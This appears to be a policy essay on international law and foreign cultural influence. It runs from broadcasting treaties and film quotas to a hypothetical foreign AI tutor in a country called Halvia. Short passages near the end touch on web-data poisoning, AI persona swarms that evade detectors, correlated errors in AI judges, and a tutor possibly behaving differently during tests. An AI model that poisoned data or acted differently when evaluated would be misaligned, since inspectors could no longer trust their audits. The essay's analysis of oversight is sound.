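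In September 1936, delegates from 28 countries agreed on a League of Nations treaty about *the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937). Each government promised to stop stations on its territory from inciting people elsewhere to war or revolt. It also promised to stop broadcasts likely to harm relations between countries through statements that the broadcaster knew, or should have known, were false. Governments also had to write these duties into the rules for private stations. The convention did not restrict honest persuasion, and one article required governments to supply one another, on request, with material for programmes about their own way of life.

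The convention took effect in 1938 without Germany, Italy, Japan or the United States, and the Second World War began the next year. By the 1980s, its ban on lies and incitement appealed most to governments that censored what their own people heard. According to the United Nations' list of members, the Soviet Union ratified it in 1983, and Hungary, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Afghanistan and Mongolia had followed by 1985. The Soviet government, which had jammed Western radio for decades, reserved the right to take any measures to preserve its interests and refused to let a court hear a dispute unless every party agreed. Between 1982 and 1985 the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain all left. France explained that its new broadcasting law, which had ended the state's monopoly, seemed incompatible with the convention.

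Satellites made the problem harder. A radio or television signal from a ground station fades with distance, but a single satellite could reach another state's citizens without that state's cooperation or consent, as Hagelin explained at the time in *Prior Consent*. The UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982) therefore called on any government planning a satellite television service for another country to notify that country first, consult it on request, and begin only after reaching an agreement. The principles exempted unavoidable spillover and made states responsible for broadcasts by anyone under their jurisdiction, which would have covered private companies.

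The UN General Assembly adopted the principles by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. Western states voted against them, according to *Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen* (1984). The principles had little effect because such resolutions are only recommendations and the opponents included countries with much of the world's satellite technology and popular television. Governments that disliked foreign channels policed their own citizens instead. Iran banned private satellite dishes in the mid-1990s, but millions of Iranians have watched satellite television anyway.

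The opponents had a principle on their side as well as an interest, since Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". The binding treaty that followed in 1966 lets governments restrict this right by law where necessary, for example to protect national security or public morals. Rawls's shorter list of human rights includes no right this broad. A minimal order built on his list would let Halvia's councils ban the foreign tutor because they disliked it, but under the Universal Declaration they would need a much better reason, because the girl herself has a claim to hear what foreigners think about scholarships.

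### Cultural quotas and American trade pressure

In 2005 governments tried to protect culture without restricting what foreigners may send. The United Nations' *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* affirms states' sovereign right to adopt policies that protect cultural diversity on their territory, and it set up an international fund. UNESCO's members approved it by 148 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel opposed. *U.N. Body Endorses Cultural Protection* (Washington Post, October 2005) quotes Benin's delegate: "Not all countries are equal -- some need to be protected." American officials feared that governments would use the treaty to obstruct trade in films, which had earned the United States $16 billion abroad in 2004. One official called the treaty "trade policy by cultural ministers", according to *US pulls out all stops as UNESCO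 backs culture treaty* (IP-Watch, 2005). The delegate and the official could both be right, because a rule that protects Halvian films also protects Halvian film companies.

The convention's weak point is its relation to trade law. In 2005, officials gave IP-Watch conflicting interpretations of Article 20, which says that the convention doesn't change members' obligations under other treaties. The United States later challenged China's restrictions on who could import foreign films, books and music, and in 2009 the World Trade Organization ruled against the restrictions, even though China belonged to the convention. A country can therefore give up much of its recognized right to protect its culture by signing trade agreements.

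The European Union avoided this trap by refusing to open its film and television market under the 1994 General Agreement on Trade in Services. Since 1989 it has required broadcasters, where practicable, to give European works most of their airtime, excluding time for news, sport and a few other categories. A 2018 revision requires streaming services to fill at least 30 percent of their catalogues with European works and to display them prominently.

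Smaller countries have found it harder to refuse. In 2006, South Korea halved the number of days a year that cinemas had to show Korean films, from 146 to 73, so that trade talks with the United States could begin. Korean films' share of the home market fell over the next two years, then recovered to more than half. By then, the quality of the films may have mattered more than the quota, though the quota had also given the industry time to improve.

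The pressure has since grown more open. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs against foreign rules burdening American technology companies, and its examples included requirements that American streaming services fund local productions. That May he called for a 100 percent tariff on films made abroad. The European Commission must evaluate its rules by 19 December 2026, so it has to decide during this dispute whether to keep the quotas.

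If the minimal order bars the dominant power from threatening to switch off Halvia's tutor, it presumably also bars threats of tariffs to make Halvia drop a film quota. That ban on threats might do more for Halvian culture than any limit on persuasion, because it would leave the councils free to use subsidies, quotas and their own school rules.

Quotas would still be hard to apply to AI. A regulator can count films because each is a separate work with a country of origin. The tutor's advice about the grandmother draws on text from everywhere, so nobody could tell whether 30 percent of the advice was Halvian. Halvia could require schools to offer a local tutor beside the foreign one, but that quota would apply to suppliers and would not change the foreign tutor's answers.

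### The coercion test

International law already forbids states to intervene in one another's affairs. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States for arming rebels against its government and mining its harbours. In its 1986 judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion and concerns something that a state may decide freely, such as its choice of "political, economic, social and cultural system".

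Halvia's case therefore meets the first condition, since the foreign tutor and office assistant affect its cultural system and perhaps its political one. It doesn't meet the second, because nobody has coerced Halvia. The coercion requirement is sensible, because without it an ambassador who argued for a treaty or a charity that campaigned for girls' schools could put their government in breach of the law. But it excludes nearly all the influence in the Halvian story.

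Some lawyers want a broader definition of coercion. *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations* (Bayer, 2025) would count any politically motivated conduct, including disinformation, that has the same effect as force. Governments disagree about how far to go. Germany accepts that election disinformation may count if it leads to serious unrest such as riots. Austria would count some disinformation that makes a state change its behaviour involuntarily, and Costa Rica would count coordinated campaigns that mislead voters about an election or its candidates. A tutor's sincere advice about family duty would not be intervention under any of these three positions, because they are all about disinformation.

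A second obstacle is that the rule binds only states. A government is responsible for a company's conduct if the company acts on the government's instructions or under its "effective control", a standard the Court set in the Nicaragua case and has kept since. Bayer applies this to Elon Musk's support for a far-right party on his platform X before Germany's 2025 election. No state was known to have directed that support, so no state would be responsible even if it had amounted to prohibited intervention. A country that retaliated against the company's home state would itself break the law.

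Some governments rely on a different rule that doesn't require coercion. According to *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026), France and the African Union hold that any unauthorized access to a country's computer systems violates its sovereignty. This rule would protect Halvia if foreign agents broke into the ministry's computers and altered the text it was using to train a national model. It wouldn't apply to the tutor, because Halvian parents authorized it. It also might not cover every attack on training data. Kurosaki cites research showing that someone could have corrupted parts of the datasets behind major models for as little as $60. Developers collect much of that data from public websites, so an attacker can buy an abandoned web address and change what it displays without breaking into any computer system.

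### Toma's case for covering influence nobody intends

In *Algorithmic Foreign Influence*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare, Toma (2025) argues that the law should no longer depend on intent. The main example is from Kenya. Before the 2022 elections, Mozilla researchers found more than 130 TikTok videos containing ethnic hate speech and other inflammatory material, with over four million views in total. They found no foreign order to spread the videos. An algorithm designed abroad to hold people's attention recommended them to users.

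Toma argues that if a foreign system distorts a country's politics or makes its languages less visible, the damage is much the same whether or not anyone intended it. The law can already hold a factory liable for pollution without proof of negligence, and financial regulators act on risks to the whole system without identifying a wrongdoer. Toma therefore proposes a legal category, algorithmic foreign influence, for measurable effects on another country's political debate, culture or language that no government intends. Companies whose systems have such effects would have to disclose how the systems work, assess their effects and allow independent audits. Toma opposes blanket bans and rules that confine data to one country, because they would split up the internet without solving the problem.

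The comparison with pollution is only partly convincing. People living near a factory don't ask for its smoke, whereas Halvian families asked for the tutor. Scientists can also agree on how much lead in water is harmful, but there is no comparable threshold for individualism in advice to teenagers. Toma's category requires a measurable effect, but Toma doesn't specify a baseline. If the baseline is what Halvians would have believed without any foreign system, every foreign search engine, news site and music service has an effect.

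The Kenyan example also raises a difficulty that Toma doesn't address. By his account, TikTok's algorithm promoted pro-government narratives and suppressed dissenting voices. A new power to regulate such algorithms would normally go to the government, which in this case had benefited from the distortion. Toma's test is whether a foreign system restricts "a state's ability to shape its own civic and epistemic domain". A free foreign newspaper also restricts that ability when people in a dictatorship read it.

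His remedies are better than his test. An impact assessment doesn't block any speech, and a company required to do one could no longer use the excuse that nobody had measured its tutor's bias in Halvian.

### Six possible rules

A minimal order could do nothing about persuasion, or it could adopt one or more of five rules. Some of these rules would be much more useful than others to a ruler who wants to seal off a country.

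| Rule | Influence it would stop | Exchange it would block | Use to a ruler who wants isolation | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | None | None | There is nothing to breach |
| Disclosure of who built and tuned a system | Influence that needs a hidden sponsor | Very little | A way to brand critics as foreign agents | Leaks, contracts and audits |
| Ban on covert or manipulative persuasion by states | Secret tuning, forged evidence | Secret help for dissidents | A pretext for calling criticism manipulation | Rarely, without an insider |
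| Duty to let each society set defaults | Unintended slant in everyday advice | Little, if users can change the setting | One official view in every tutor | Simple tests |
| Prior consent for foreign AI services | Whatever the government refuses | Possibly all foreign AI | A legal right to refuse everything | Easily for online services, hardly at all for downloaded models |
| Aid for local alternatives | Dependence for lack of a choice | None | Money for an official tutor | Missing payments or accounts |

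### The case for no limit

An opponent of any limit can point to the girl, who asks the tutor about the scholarship partly because she already knows what her elders think. If the councils may block advice that departs from Halvian custom, she loses the second opinion whenever it differs from her elders' view. Governments are also poor judges of what their citizens should be allowed to find convincing, since they often have something to lose. The Soviet Union's enthusiasm for the 1936 convention suggests that repressive governments would use a new treaty to justify blocking foreign speech.

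The measured harms give little reason to take that risk. Values in different countries moved apart during four decades of American films and websites, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot barely changed anyone's mind. Outside influence can also do good, as cable television seems to have done for women in Indian villages. Too much restriction is also harder to correct than too little, because a society can later reject foreign ideas it has heard but may never learn about the ones it missed.

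This is a strong argument against letting governments block what their citizens hear, but not against rules that block nothing. Halvians who learn who paid for the office assistant's advice on land titles can still take that advice. The girl's second opinion is also worth much less if a foreign government has secretly arranged it, and having no limit then protects that government's freedom rather than hers.

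The point about correcting mistakes is weaker than it looks. Halvians can drop a foreign opinion, but a language that has passed its tipping point may not recover, and once people stop taking land quarrels to the elders, no one learns how to settle them. Also, the reassuring evidence comes from films and from a chatbot whose subject seldom came up, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a tutor that a child consults every evening.

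### Disclosure and a ban on deception

A disclosure rule would make a company publish who built its system, who paid for changes to it and which governments asked for those changes. This would do little for the girl, since warnings didn't protect people from biased writing assistants. It would be more useful to the councils, journalists and rival suppliers, who have time to act on the information.

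Toma suggests extending the American law on foreign agents, which makes people who work for a foreign government or company disclose it. The danger is that such a law could cover the wrong people. Russia has used its own foreign-agent law to label journalists and charities as foreign agents. A safer rule would apply to the AI system and its maker, but never to a Halvian who repeats the system's output.

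*What Is So Foreign About Foreign Influence Operations?* (Ördén and Pamment, 2021) gives a further reason to leave citizens out. It finds that foreignness alone is a poor test of whether influence is legitimate. Malta has sold citizenship to investors, so a buyer with few ties to the country could speak on its politics as a citizen, while someone who had lived there for decades might still count as foreign. Ördén and Pamment would judge influence outside wars and elections mainly by whether it uses deceptive techniques.

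A ban on covert persuasion by states follows that advice, and it matches Pettit's distinction between reasoned and alien control. The dominant power's ambassador could openly praise individual land titles, but her government couldn't secretly pay to have the assistant favour them. The ban would hurt dissidents in closed countries, where open help from abroad can get them arrested and secret help may be the only kind available.

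The ban would also be hard to enforce. Auditors might find that the assistant favours individual land titles, but it could have learned that from land bills around the world without anyone paying for it. They would need payment records or an insider to prove intent. The ban is still worth having, because it would give Halvia clear grounds for complaint when a leak occurred.

Covert campaigns from outside the tutor are no easier to catch. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, point out that detectors usually look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, but AI can run thousands of fake personas that each write differently. They propose a UN-backed observatory that would collect warning signs from platforms and AI companies and keep a public database of confirmed campaigns. Its board would include independent engineers and civil society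 groups as well as governments.

### Who sets the defaults

A duty to let each society set defaults comes closest to answering the Halvians' complaint that none of their institutions can question the tutor. The company would have to accept Halvia's instructions on how the tutor should treat family, land and religion when a user hasn't said what she wants. Inspectors could check compliance by asking the tutor the same questions with and without the instructions.

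A government that didn't dare to ban a popular foreign tutor could use this rule to turn the tutor into a patient, well-informed spokesman for itself. The danger would be smaller if users could switch to another default, including the maker's own, and if no default could require the tutor to deny facts or help violate basic human rights. UNESCO's cultural diversity convention similarly forbids anyone to invoke it to infringe freedom of expression or information.

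A twelve-year-old will probably keep the default setting, so it still matters who writes it. Halvia's councils could offer several defaults from different communities and let parents choose. That would also avoid giving every family the same advice.

### Permission and payment

Requiring prior consent would give Halvia the most bargaining power, because Halvia could keep a foreign tutor out until the company agreed to audits. A dictator would get the same power and would not have to give a reason. A government can get much of the benefit without the rule, since it already chooses its schools' textbooks and its ministries' software and can refuse to buy a tutor that fails its tests. The rule would mainly add power over what people use at home, and the history of satellite dishes suggests that it would work badly there.

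Aid for local alternatives wouldn't block any cross-border persuasion, and there is plenty of demand for it. By January 2026, according to a count Kurosaki cites, there were nearly 130 national projects in more than 50 countries to build AI free of foreign control. Rawls's duty of assistance wouldn't cover Halvia, which already has decent institutions, so the minimal order would need a new duty. If the dominant power chose the projects, it could favour those that suited it, so a common fund would be better. The fund could pay for an open archive of Halvian writing and council records. Any developer could train on the archive, which would also improve foreign tutors and give a ruler less control than a single official model would.

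### A judge that belongs to the dominant power

Inspectors checking whether a tutor manipulates people would need to examine far more answers than they could read. They would therefore use AI, and the best AI would come from the dominant power. Its ratings could be biased even if nobody cheated. A model whose default values favour independence may rate advice to take the scholarship as balanced and advice to stay with the grandmother as pressure.

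A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two AI judges each miss 20 percent of manipulative answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4 percent of them. If they miss the same answers, the figure stays at 20 percent. Models from different companies are similar enough that this could happen.

Some checks don't require anyone to decide what counts as persuasion. Inspectors could ask the tutor a secret set of questions every month and look for sudden changes in its answers. If it recommended leaving home in 50 percent of 400 answers one month and 65 percent the next, the change would be very unlikely to be due to chance. This test wouldn't reveal a slant that was there from the start. To find such a slant, Halvians from different communities would have to read a sample of answers. Inspectors would also have to disguise their questions, in case the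 tutor behaved differently during a test.

Even a proven breach might have no consequences. In the Nicaragua case, the United States stayed away from the main hearings, lost, and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In its judgment, the International Court of Justice repeated its 1949 warning that a right to intervene "would be reserved for the most powerful States". The dominant power could likewise use a right to punish manipulative persuasion against its rivals' propaganda, while no one could enforce that right against it.

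The minimal order should therefore rely most on rules that work without a verdict on manipulation. These include disclosure, adjustable defaults, a common fund, and a duty on companies to let customers take their records to another supplier. If Halvia's schools can change tutors within a term, for example, the councils don't have to prove that the old tutor was manipulating children.
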